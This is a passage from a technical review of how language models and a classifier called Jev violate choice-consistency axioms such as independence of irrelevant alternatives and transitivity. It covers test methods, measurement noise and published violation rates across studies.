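Tests of direction detect a change in which option is preferred, and tests of magnitude detect a change in the odds. The outcome of a test of direction depends heavily on how close the two options were to begin with. A shift of 0.3 nats against the favourite lowers a probability of 0.55 to 0.48, which reverses the preference, but it lowers 0.90 only to 0.87, which does not. A researcher can therefore raise or lower the reversal rate by choosing closer or more lopsided pairs.

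In the Jev study, adding an option other than a paraphrase changed the top choice for 5–6% of all banking messages, but for 14–16% of those where both the correct label and its strongest rival had a probability of at least 5%. Buchanan and Foster likewise conclude that unstable odds are visible in their models' choices only near indifference.

Measuring the magnitude of the shift in log-odds avoids this dependence but gives a lot of weight to small changes near 0 and 1. An increase in probability from 0.990 to 0.999 is a shift of 2.3 nats, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.60 is only 0.4, although most users would care more about the second change. Rounding also makes these extreme values unreliable. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01 and often returns exactly zero, for which the log-odds are infinite. Rajput and colleagues add 0.005 to each probability before taking the ratio, which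 caps the log-odds at 5.3 nats.

The size of a shift also depends on the scale of the logits. If adding an option changes the gap between two logits by a fixed amount, halving the temperature doubles the shift in log-odds without changing which option is most likely. Training can also change the scale. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk, but doubled the target gaps between logits from the first copy to the second, and again from the second to the third. Their independence index, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50. These scores correspond to shifts of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1 nats. The shifts grew faster than the scale, so the scale explains only part of the decline. Even so, a low score can partly reflect strong preferences.

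A test of direction and a test of Luce's condition can disagree about the same chooser. The chooser with a fixed ranking and a 10% error rate picks "phone screen" over "hold" with odds of 9 to 1 when those are the only two options. Adding "reject" raises the odds to 18 to 1, because half of the errors now go to "reject" instead of "hold". This doubling violates Luce's condition, with a log-odds shift of 0.69 nats. The chooser still passes a test of direction if the experimenter collects enough picks from each menu, because its most probable pick always follows its ranking.

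Testing the size of a violation requires choice probabilities, and estimating these from picks takes many calls. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of their open models, which takes only one pass per menu, but sampled the OpenAI and Anthropic models 50 times on each three-option menu. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, 50 picks give an estimate of the log-odds with a standard error of 0.29 nats. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.41 nats, so a real shift of 0.2 nats on a single menu would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

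The noise also biases any measure that ignores the sign of the shift, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. With 50 picks per menu, a chooser whose odds never changed would score about 0.84 on Buchanan and Foster's index instead of 1. Mirroring would raise the score to about 0.89 by doubling the number of picks. Rajput and colleagues subtract the variation between repeated calls to deal with the bias.

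### Statistical tests of independence

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether one set of scores, one per option, could plausibly have produced the picks from every menu. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) used such a test in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, where people judged which of several pictured foods was most like a target. The test fits the scores to all the menus together and uses them to predict how often people should pick each option from each menu. It then adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual counts, each divided by the predicted count. A large total means no single set of scores fits.

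Suppose a model chooses between "phone screen" and "hold" 100 times, and picks "phone screen" 60 times and "hold" 40 times. In another 100 calls with "reject" added, it picks "phone screen" 45 times, "hold" 50 times and "reject" 5 times. Under Luce's condition, the odds between "phone screen" and "hold" are the same in both menus, so the best estimate of the share for "phone screen" combines the two sets of picks, which gives 105 out of 195, or 53.8%. The predicted counts for "phone screen" and "hold" are then 53.8 and 46.2 without "reject", and 51.2 and 43.8 with it. The test statistic is 3.1, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The most frequent pick has changed, but the data are still compatible with constant odds. With 200 calls per menu and the same proportions, the statistic would double to 6.3 and the test would reject independence.

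Whether a test rejects independence depends on the number of calls as well as on the language model. With enough calls, a test will detect even a trivial shift, and testing 100 triples at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms on average even if independence holds in all of them. Corrêa and colleagues guard against false alarms by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. They also estimate the size of the violation with a statistical model that adds a random disturbance to each option's score on each menu. The standard deviation of the disturbance was about 14% of the standard deviation of the scores, both for questions designed to provoke violations and for random ones.

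Pooling choices from different groups can create a violation where none exists. Corrêa and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, each of which satisfies Luce's condition for a and b. The first group's odds of a over b are always 2 to 3, and the second's are always 9 to 1. When the third option is c, 90% of the second group picks it, so most of the remaining picks come from the first group and favour b. When the third option is d, half of the first group picks it and none of the second does, so a is ahead. The pooled odds of a over b rise from 0.8 to 2.75, although neither group's odds have changed. An experimenter who pools a model's picks across different job applicants or system prompts could find the same kind of false violation. Calculating the odds shift for each prompt before averaging avoids this.

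Random utility is a weaker condition than Luce's. To measure how far a language model departs from it, we can calculate the distance between the model's choice probabilities and the nearest set of probabilities that a random utility model could produce. Unlike a count of reversals, this distance takes all the menus into account together. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) applies this measure to GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which chose from 8,807 menus of Apple Watches, drawn from a set of 18 and including every pair and triple. DeepSeek V4 Flash deviated less from random utility than GPT-6 Luna did.

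Even 8,807 menus are only about 3% of those possible with 18 options. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that any general test of independence with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Practical tests therefore check for particular kinds of violation, such as the effect of a dominated option or a clone, and a model that passes one may still fail another.

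## How often language models violate independence, in pairs and in sets

Published violation rates range from about 1% to 65%, and the tests differ as much as the models do. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Alok Upadhyay's study of film recommenders, reports the highest rates and is the source of the claimed gap between pairs and sets.

### Film recommendations

Upadhyay tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini on recommendation scenarios built from MovieLens-100K, a public collection of film ratings. Depending on the model, they violated transitivity in 5–13% of tests and Sen's beta in 4–6%. They violated IIA and Sen's alpha far more often, in 30–59% and 37–65% of tests respectively.

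The study's abstract gives these ranges without the scoring rules, the temperature or the order of the options, so the high rates are hard to interpret. When a third option is added to a pair, random picks would violate independence 33% of the time, or 50% if trials won by the new option are excluded. The 59% rate is higher than both. Either at least one model reversed its choice more often than random picks would, which position bias can cause, or the study counted violations differently. For example, if it checked the pick from three films against all three pairs, random picks would produce violations 75% of the time, and 59% would be better than chance.

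When a model picks a single option, IIA and alpha are the same condition, so the study must have either scored them differently or let the models name more than one film. The beta violations suggest that it let them name more than one, since a model that always names one option can't violate beta.

Beta doesn't fit the proposed split between pairs and sets. Like alpha, it compares the choice from one menu with the choice from a larger one, yet it had the lowest violation rate. This may only be because the models rarely named two films as equally good, so the test seldom applied.

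A separate study of film preferences found nearly the same transitivity range, which makes the range easier to trust. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), language models compared films two at a time, and 3.8–12.7% of triples contained a cycle, against 25% for random picks. The study also calculated the rate expected under a Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model usually fitted to such data. It gives each film one score and derives the probability that one film beats another from the difference between their scores. The expected rate was 16.1–19.9%, so the language models were more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

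### Portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on portfolios with expected returns of 2–18% and standard deviations of 10–55%. They scored a triple for transitivity only when the first two comparisons formed a chain, such as a over b and b over c, so a random chooser would violate transitivity half the time. Four models never violated it, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, violated it in 14% of cases.

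The independence index is 1 if adding a worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, 0.8 if it changes them by a factor of 1.5, and 0.5 if it changes them by a factor of 3. Scores ranged from 0.920 to 0.122, and the lowest score corresponds to a change by a factor of 15.

| Model | Transitivity index | Independence index | Corresponding change in odds | Kappa | Shift in points of return |
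|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2-fold | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4-fold | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5-fold | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6-fold | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1-fold | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4-fold | 0.488 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0-fold | 0.284 | 3.8 |
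| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0-fold | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1-fold | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2-fold | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6-fold | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15.4-fold | 1.482 | 1.8 |

The transitivity, independence and kappa columns come from Buchanan and Foster, and the other two are calculated from them. Kappa measures how strongly a model's logits respond to the portfolios. It is how many nats the gap between two logits grows when one portfolio improves by one unit of utility, equivalent to one percentage point of expected return.

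Models with a larger kappa tend to score lower on independence. Among the seven open models, the rank correlation between the two is −0.96, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Across all twelve models, it is −0.58, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the second-largest kappa but scores 0.802 on independence.

Dividing each shift in log-odds by kappa converts it into the extra return that would have had the same effect. The conversion is rough because each index is an average over many menus. Gemma 4 has the worst index, but its shift is equivalent to only about 1.8 points of return, compared with about 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best index. Llama's odds moved little partly because its preferences were weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does well on both measures, and Gemma 2 does badly on both.

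A model that picked at random would score a perfect 1 on this index, because its odds between any two options would be even on every menu. Random picking alone therefore cannot explain a low score, although sampling noise does make the OpenAI and Anthropic scores somewhat too low.

The low scores do not depend on one phrasing of the question. When Buchanan and Foster gave the seven open models two other wordings of the prompt, Gemma 4 still scored only 0.28 and 0.26, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.90 and 0.84. Transitivity scores stayed between 0.89 and 1.00.

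The transitivity index measures only the direction of a preference, while the independence index measures its strength, so these results don't show that models are worse at choosing from three options than from two. Buchanan and Foster report that the order of the models' preferences was relatively stable but their strength was not, which is the same pattern Rajput and colleagues found in Jev.

### Office decisions

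PrefGraph's benchmark of GPT-4o-mini produced much lower rates than the film study. It has ten cases in each of five scenarios: customer support, IT alerts, content moderation, job screening and procurement. Each case ran under five system prompts, giving 250 combinations of case and prompt. For each combination, the model chose an action from each of the ten pairs and from five of the ten triples, at a temperature of zero.

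PrefGraph counted 2 reversals in IT alerts, 3 in customer support, 8 in procurement, 9 in content moderation and 15 in job screening. Each scenario has 250 three-option menus (10 cases × 5 prompts × 5 triples), so the rates range from 0.8% to 6%. The rate for the whole benchmark is 3% (37 of 1,250), compared with 75% expected by chance.

The denominator is slightly uncertain because PrefGraph also states that only 150 of the 250 combinations had enough data. If the missing combinations were spread evenly, the rates would be 1.3–10%. But the lower figures are more likely, because PrefGraph's pass rates for each scenario and prompt are all multiples of 10%, as expected if all ten cases counted. The rates could be lower still if PrefGraph counted contradicted pairs instead of menus, since one pick from a triple can contradict two pairs.

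PrefGraph also checked whether a single strict ranking could explain all 15 answers for a given combination. It could in 74% of combinations for job screening and in 92% for IT alerts. A random chooser would pass this test about once in 2,000 attempts, because there are 248,832 ways to answer the 15 menus and only 120 rankings of five actions.

At least five of the combinations that failed the ranking test did so without a reversal between a pair and a triple. In customer support, 6 of the 50 combinations failed, but there were only 3 reversals. In IT alerts, 4 failed and there were 2 reversals. The failures without a reversal must have involved another kind of contradiction, such as a cycle among pairs.

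The order of the options may explain some of the reversals. PrefGraph prints the two job-screening menus as "hold, phone-screen" and "auto-reject, hold, phone-screen", and the model chose the second entry both times. If the prompts listed the actions in that order, a tendency to pick the second entry would be enough to produce the reversal.

Randomness is a less likely explanation. When PrefGraph asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, only 8–12% of menus produced more than one answer. Fewer combinations passed a test of random utility on these data than had passed the ranking test at temperature zero, and the gap was 20 to 30 percentage points in most scenarios. That drop is hard to interpret because 20 answers per menu can violate regularity by chance. A model that picks "hold" 95% of the time from both a pair and a triple could pick it 18 times out of 20 from the pair and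 all 20 times from the triple.

### Judging answers and ranking exam options

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested pairs and sets on the same data, using Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B to judge answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with several model-written answers to each. In pairwise comparisons, the 8B judge was intransitive in 10.8% of samples and the 70B judge in 7.6%.

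The test for sets compared how the judge ordered answers A and B when the third answer was C with how it ordered them when the third answer was D. A judge with one fixed ranking would order A and B the same way both times. When the third answer was last in the list, the order of A and B changed in 10.5% of samples for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model, almost the same as the rates of intransitivity. When the third answer was first, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. A and B kept their places in the list whether the third answer was C or D, so a change in their positions cannot have caused the reversals.

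An older study, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 1,140 exam questions with four answers each. The models scored 89–97 out of 100 for transitivity, against 59 for random picks. But the study calculated transitivity separately for each order of presentation, so a model that always picked the first answer would have scored 100. Swapping the order of two answers changed the model's pick 17–33% of the time.

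Its results on independence are doubtful. The study scored the similarity between the old and new rankings of the remaining three answers at 65–81 after removing a wrong answer, and at 50–66 after removing the correct one. Two unrelated random rankings of three answers would average 67 if an edit means inserting or deleting one item. All five models therefore scored below random when the correct answer was missing. Inconsistency alone would produce such scores only if the models reversed their own rankings quite often, so something in the scoring may have lowered the figures.

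| Study | Models | Task | Test | Result | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay | Four open models, about 4–8 billion parameters | Film recommendation | Transitivity | 5–13% fail | 25% if counted by triple |
| | | | IIA | 30–59% fail | 33–75% with three films |
| | | | Alpha | 37–65% fail | 33–75% with three films |
| | | | Beta | 4–6% fail | Depends on how many films a model may name |
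| *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* | Several | Film preference | Cycles in triples | 3.8–12.7% | 25% |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve, without reasoning | Portfolio choice | Third comparison contradicts a chain | 0–14% | 50% |
| | | | Index of constant odds | 0.12–0.92 | 1.00 |
| PrefGraph | GPT-4o-mini | Office decisions | Reversals per three-option menu | 0.8–6% | 75% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Judging answers | Transitivity | 7.6–10.8% fail | 25% if counted by triple |
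| | | | Order of two answers changes with the third | 7.1–17.0% | 50% |
| *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* | Five, including GPT-4o | Ranking exam answers | Transitivity score | 89–97 | 59 |
| | | | Similarity after removing a wrong answer | 65–81 | 67 |

### How much of the gap noise could explain

Random errors alone produce more violations of contraction consistency than of transitivity, so the gap in the film study suggests a menu effect only if it is larger than noise would produce. We can estimate the noise from the number of cycles, then predict how many contraction violations a chooser with no menu effect would make.

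The prediction depends on the kind of noise. If the chooser has a fixed ranking and a constant error rate e, the same for pairs and triples, it produces cycles at a rate of e(1 − e). So 5% of triples contain a cycle if e is about 5%, and 13% do if e is about 15%. If the chooser instead satisfies Luce's condition exactly, and each option is stronger than the next by the same factor, a factor of 5.2 gives cycles in 5% of triples and a factor of 2.67 gives them in 13%.

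| Cycles among pairs | Predicted contraction violations, fixed ranking with errors | Predicted contraction violations, Luce's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 32% |
| 13% | 38% | 53% |

These predictions count a violation if the pick from three options contradicts any of the pairwise choices. Luce's condition gives higher figures because the third option takes some of the picks. With a factor of 2.67 between each option and the next, the favourite beats the runner-up 73% of the time in a pair but wins only 66% of picks from all three.

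Upadhyay found alpha violation rates of 37–65%. If the model with the fewest cycles also had the fewest alpha violations, and the model with the most cycles had the most, Luce-type noise would leave 5 to 12 percentage points of these rates unexplained. A fixed ranking with errors would leave 22 to 27 points unexplained. The 22 to 27 point estimate may be closer to the truth, because the film preferences in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* contained fewer cycles than predicted by a Bradley–Terry model, which satisfies Luce's condition.

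Both calculations assume menus of three films. With longer menus, errors could cause more failures even without a menu effect. A temperature of zero would remove the randomness, leaving option order as the main alternative to a menu effect. Without the menu lengths and temperature, the film study shows that its models often failed some set-based tests, but not that they are worse at choosing from sets than their pairwise errors would predict.

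The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for Tripathi and colleagues' results. A chooser with a fixed ranking and a constant error rate e contradicts itself on a repeated pair at a rate of 2e(1 − e), twice its rate of cycles. If the reported rates of intransitivity are shares of triples, the two judges should have contradicted themselves on about 22% and 15% of repeated pairs. They actually changed the order of A and B in at most 17.0% and 13.5% of samples, even though the third answer was different.

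That comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the sets, because Tripathi and colleagues varied the order of the answers in the pairwise test but kept A and B in the same order in the set-based one. Position bias could therefore add contradictions only to the pairs. Still, the sharp split in the film study doesn't appear here or in PrefGraph's data. PrefGraph's 3% reversal rate is below the film study's lowest rate of intransitivity, though the model and the task are different.

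### Inconsistency in pairs

Pairwise choices are not always consistent either, though varying answers alone don't prove inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues that researchers must first decide how much of a model's choice distribution has to favour an option to count as a preference.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter standard than the absence of cycles. If a model picks a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, it must pick a over c at a rate no lower than the higher of the two. For example, a model that picks a over b 80% of the time and b over c 80% of the time must pick a over c at least 80% of the time. If it picks a over c only 60% of the time, it violates the standard, even though its preferences contain no cycle.

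A chooser that compares one score per option, with independent noise of the same size added to each, always meets this standard. The study calls such choosers random utility models, though the term usually also covers mixtures of different rankings. In every combination of model and dataset, the observed violations were significantly larger than the study estimated sampling noise alone would produce (p < 0.01). These combinations included gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, choosing between outcomes in dilemmas about driverless cars. The study's preferred explanation is that models mix several rankings.

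This seems to conflict with *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, which reports fewer violations, even of strong stochastic transitivity, than a Bradley–Terry model predicts. But the film study counts how many triples violate the condition, while the study of latent orderings measures how large the worst violations are. Violations could be rare but too large for noise to explain. The studies also used different tasks.

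Language models have shown little intransitivity when choosing between gambles. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models pairs of gambles from earlier experiments on people. One gamble, for example, offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and another offered an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75. They used 60,000 choices to compare statistical models of transitive choice with one that allowed any pattern of choice probabilities. They found substantial evidence of intransitivity in only 11 of 600 comparisons.

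All the violations came from models tuned for chat or instructions. The base models had none, but that doesn't necessarily make them more rational. A language model that picked each gamble in a pair with a probability of one half would satisfy both of the transitive models of choice in the test, because it would show no preference in any pair.

A model that is consistent across pairs may also express different preferences when asked another kind of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large and statistically significant inconsistencies between answers to different forms of question. It warns algorithm designers that the preferences they obtain depend on how they ask and which model they use.

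### Choices from a budget

The best consistency scores come from very large menus. In a budget experiment, the chooser divides a fixed sum between two goods whose prices change from question to question, and every affordable combination is on the menu.

Economists analyse such choices with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a chooser buys bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, it reveals that it considers A at least as good as B. A chain of such choices can reveal the same preference indirectly. In either case, GARP forbids the chooser from buying B when A costs strictly less. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they could have come from maximising a utility function.

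Suppose a chooser has 10 dollars. When apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When apples cost 2 dollars and pears cost 1, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. It spends all 10 dollars each time, but the bundle it bought the other time would have cost only 8. Its choices therefore imply that each bundle is better than the other, which violates GARP.

The usual measure of how severe the contradictions are is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the largest share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear when a bundle counts as affordable only if it costs no more than that share. In the example, the index is 0.8 because neither bundle costs less than 80% of the budget. An index of 1 means there are no contradictions, except in some special cases where a bundle costs exactly as much as the budget.

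*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models 25 such decisions at a time, some about risk and others about dividing money between people.

| Chooser | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People in comparable experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

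All four models scored significantly higher than simulated choosers that divided the money at random. They were at least as consistent as people, and GPT and DeepSeek were more consistent than any of the human averages.

These results count against the idea that models become inconsistent whenever a menu has more than two options. They are weaker evidence about choosing from a list, because a budget experiment describes the menu by its prices, so the model doesn't read the options one by one and no option has a position in a list. A model can also get a perfect score by following a simple rule. If it always spent half its money on each good, it would satisfy GARP at any prices, because those choices maximise the product of the two quantities.

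The CCEI also penalizes small inconsistencies less than a count of reversals does. A choice that contradicts an earlier one but wastes only 1% of the budget lowers the index to no less than 0.99, while a test of single choices would count it as a full violation. Good results in one task may not carry over to another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from a range of such tests that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

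### Models and menus still to test

The studies in the comparison table offer little evidence about models that reason before they answer. The newest models in the table include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B. Buchanan and Foster chose models that could answer with a single token, which excludes models such as Claude Opus 5.5, whose thinking users cannot switch off. They also let four small open models explain their reasoning before answering, but for that condition they report only position bias and risk preferences, not the independence index.

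The study of Apple Watch choices tested two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it measured distance from random utility, which cannot be converted into a reversal rate or an odds shift.

Even benchmarks designed to measure consistency often don't test whether a model's choice changes when options are added or removed. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers transitivity, the order of the two options, and questions that ask for the worse option. A model could pass all three tests and still reverse its choice when a third option appears. Researchers who have tested larger sets for reversals have mostly stopped at three or four options. PrefGraph warns that consistency may be worse in working systems, which offer more options.

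## How the kind and number of added options shift the choice

Researchers who study human choice classify added options by how they relate to the existing ones, because each kind tends to shift the choice in a different direction.

| Added option | Typical effect in people | Condition the effect violates |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Splits the share of the original | Luce's condition |
| Similar option | Takes share mainly from the option it resembles | Luce's condition |
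| Dominated option | Raises the share of the option that dominates it | Luce's condition and regularity |
| Extreme option | Moves choices towards the option that is now in the middle | Luce's condition, and regularity if the middle option's share rises |

Studies have found versions of all four effects in models, though in different models and tasks, and some of the findings conflict.

### Adding one label to a pair

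The most carefully controlled evidence comes from Rajput and colleagues, who fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before taking any measurements. Their experiment cost less than seven dollars and used 299,463 calls to version 1.13.0 of Jev, which runs on its provider's servers and does not generate text.

Each test began with a text and two labels: the correct one and its rival, the wrong label that Jev rated highest when it saw the full list. For example, if a bank customer writes that a new card hasn't come, the correct label might be "card arrival" and the rival "delivery estimate". The researchers then added a third label, which could be an unrelated label (such as a news topic), a random label from the same set, the label most similar to "card arrival", the label most similar to "delivery estimate", or a paraphrase of the rival, such as "expected delivery date". They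 measured the odds shift on 647 contested texts, about a quarter of the total, in which both original labels had a probability of at least 5%.

Identical calls to Jev usually return slightly different probabilities, so an added label would seem to move the odds even if it had no effect. Each measured log-odds is a true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent, the average squared shift equals the square of the true shift, plus the error variance with two labels, plus the error variance with three. To estimate those variances, the researchers ran every set of labels twice. The difference between two runs of the same set contains two errors and no menu effect, so half of its average square is the error variance. For each text they calculated:

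y = (measured shift)² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2

Here n₂ and n₃ are the differences between repeated runs with two and three labels, respectively. The square root of the average y is the typical size of the systematic shift. For example, suppose the true shift is 0.20 nats and each measurement's error has a standard deviation of 0.10. The average squared measured shift is then 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, which has a square root of about 0.24. The correction subtracts 0.02 before the square root is taken and recovers 0.20. If the true shift were zero, the uncorrected figure would be about 0.14.

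| Added label | Share it took | Size of odds shift (nats) | Average shift towards correct label, added label last | The same, added label first | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.1% | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 5.6% |
| Random, same set | 0.1% | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 5.8% |
| Similar to correct label | 1.0% | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 5.3% |
| Similar to rival | 1.3% | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 5.4% |
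| Paraphrase of rival | 10.4% | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 14.7% |

The shares and the changes in top choice are for BANKING77, a set of banking messages. The shifts are for both BANKING77 and CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of user request. They were 1.2 to 3 times as large as the run-to-run noise in the same comparisons, which was 0.15–0.17 nats.

Even an unrelated label moved the odds by at least 0.20 nats, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. The two original labels therefore shared at least 99.9% before and after, so a 0.20-nat change in the odds between them means that one gained probability, which violates regularity. For example, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 would become about 0.65 and 0.35. Rajput and colleagues leave a test of regularity to future work, but their results already imply that Jev violates it on at least some texts, and no random utility model can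 describe those choices. Rounding Jev's probabilities to the nearest 0.01 does not explain the shifts, which were just as large when the rival had a probability of at least 10%.

An unrelated label takes 0.1% of the probability, so it can hardly ever become the top choice. When adding one changed the top choice, Jev had nearly always switched between the two original labels. A paraphrase takes more of the probability, so it could itself have become the top choice in some of the 14.7% of cases where the top choice changed.

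It is unclear how far these results apply to chat models. Jev chooses without writing out any reasoning, and each text has one correct label, whereas many questions people ask a chat model have no single correct answer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested Jev and seven text-generating models on pairs of products, one of which carried a sales claim such as "Only a few left in stock." The experimenters raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Most of the claims did not sway Jev, but the strongest ones about popularity did. None of the text models showed this pattern. The experiment shows that the same words can affect Jev and a chat model differently, but every menu had two products, so it did not test whether they also react differently to an added option.

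### Clones

The best-known version of Debreu's objection to Luce, which the pet example illustrated, is about buses. A commuter can drive or take a red bus, and drives two times in three. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Under Luce's formula, the car has a strength of 2 and each bus a strength of 1, so the commuter would now drive only half the time. With ten identical buses, the commuter would drive one time in six.

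In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model without this flaw. The chooser picks a feature at random, favoring more important ones, and discards every option that lacks it, repeating this until one option is left. If the commuter cares about privacy twice as much as about cost, they pick privacy two times in three and discard both buses. They pick cost the rest of the time, discard the car, and take either bus.

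| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| After, Luce | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After, Tversky | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

An experiment can distinguish the two models by measuring the odds of choosing the car over the red bus and over both buses together. When the second bus is added, Luce predicts that the car's odds over the red bus stay at 2, while Tversky predicts that they double to 4, a shift of 0.69 nats in log-odds. For the car over both buses together, Luce predicts that the odds halve to 1, while Tversky predicts that they stay at 2.

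Jev's response to a paraphrase of the rival lies between the two predictions:

| | Correct label | Rival | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
| After, observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |
| After, Luce | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| After, Tversky | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

The correct label kept almost all of its probability, as Tversky predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the rival, whereas a true clone should receive half. The log-odds of the correct label over the rival rose by 0.37 nats, just over half of the 0.69 expected under Tversky's model.

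The uneven split is weak evidence against Tversky, because the paraphrases were not exact copies. A language model drafted them, and some may have fitted the texts less well than the original wording, though in a quarter of cases the paraphrase scored higher. The odds of the correct label against the rival and its paraphrase combined are a fairer test, since they do not depend on how those two divide their share. The log odds fell by 0.11 nats, which is much closer to Tversky's prediction of zero than to Luce's 0.69.

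For Jev users, the main risk is that duplicating an option lowers the original's probability. The duplicated rival's probability fell from 0.34 to 0.24 on average, so a program that flagged any label above 0.30 would often stop flagging it after someone added a second name for the same category.

### Similar options

When people are offered a new option that resembles an existing one without duplicating it, the new option tends to take share mainly from the one it resembles. This is the similarity effect, which researchers also trace to Tversky's 1972 paper. Luce's condition rules it out, because under his formula a new option takes share from all the others in proportion to their existing shares.

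Jev showed the effect only when the added label was similar to the rival. Such a label moved the odds towards the correct label by 0.10 nats on average, and the Qwen model that Rajput and colleagues ran for comparison moved the same way, by 0.18 nats. If only similarity mattered, a label similar to the correct one should have moved the odds towards the rival by a comparable amount. Instead, Jev's average shift was 0.01 nats towards the correct label, which is indistinguishable from zero.

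One possible explanation is that adding any label slightly boosts the correct one. Unrelated labels boosted it by 0.05 nats and random labels by 0.03. If similar labels also gave a general boost of about 0.05 nats, and similarity itself added or subtracted another 0.05, the totals would be 0.10 and zero, close to what the researchers found. The general boost is uncertain, though, because Rajput and colleagues treat it as exploratory and it appeared only where Jev already favoured the correct label.

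The explanation also fails when the added label comes first on the list. The shift towards the correct label then grew to 0.18 nats when the added label was similar to the rival and 0.10 when it was similar to the correct label. Unrelated and random labels still had almost no average effect (−0.01 and +0.05). A label similar to the correct one therefore helped it more than an unrelated label did, which is the opposite of a similarity effect.

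The shifts behind these averages vary a lot from text to text. Labels similar to the rival typically moved the odds by 0.24–0.32 nats, but the average shift was only 0.10, so the odds must have moved the other way on many texts. An added option's resemblance to the rival therefore helps predict the average shift over thousands of texts, but is little help in predicting the shift on any one text.

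### Dominated options

A decoy is a dominated option that is worse than one existing option, the target, in every respect, but worse than the other, the competitor, in only some. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the target, which is called the attraction effect. A decoy usually resembles the target more than it resembles the competitor, so the similarity effect would make people less likely to choose the target.

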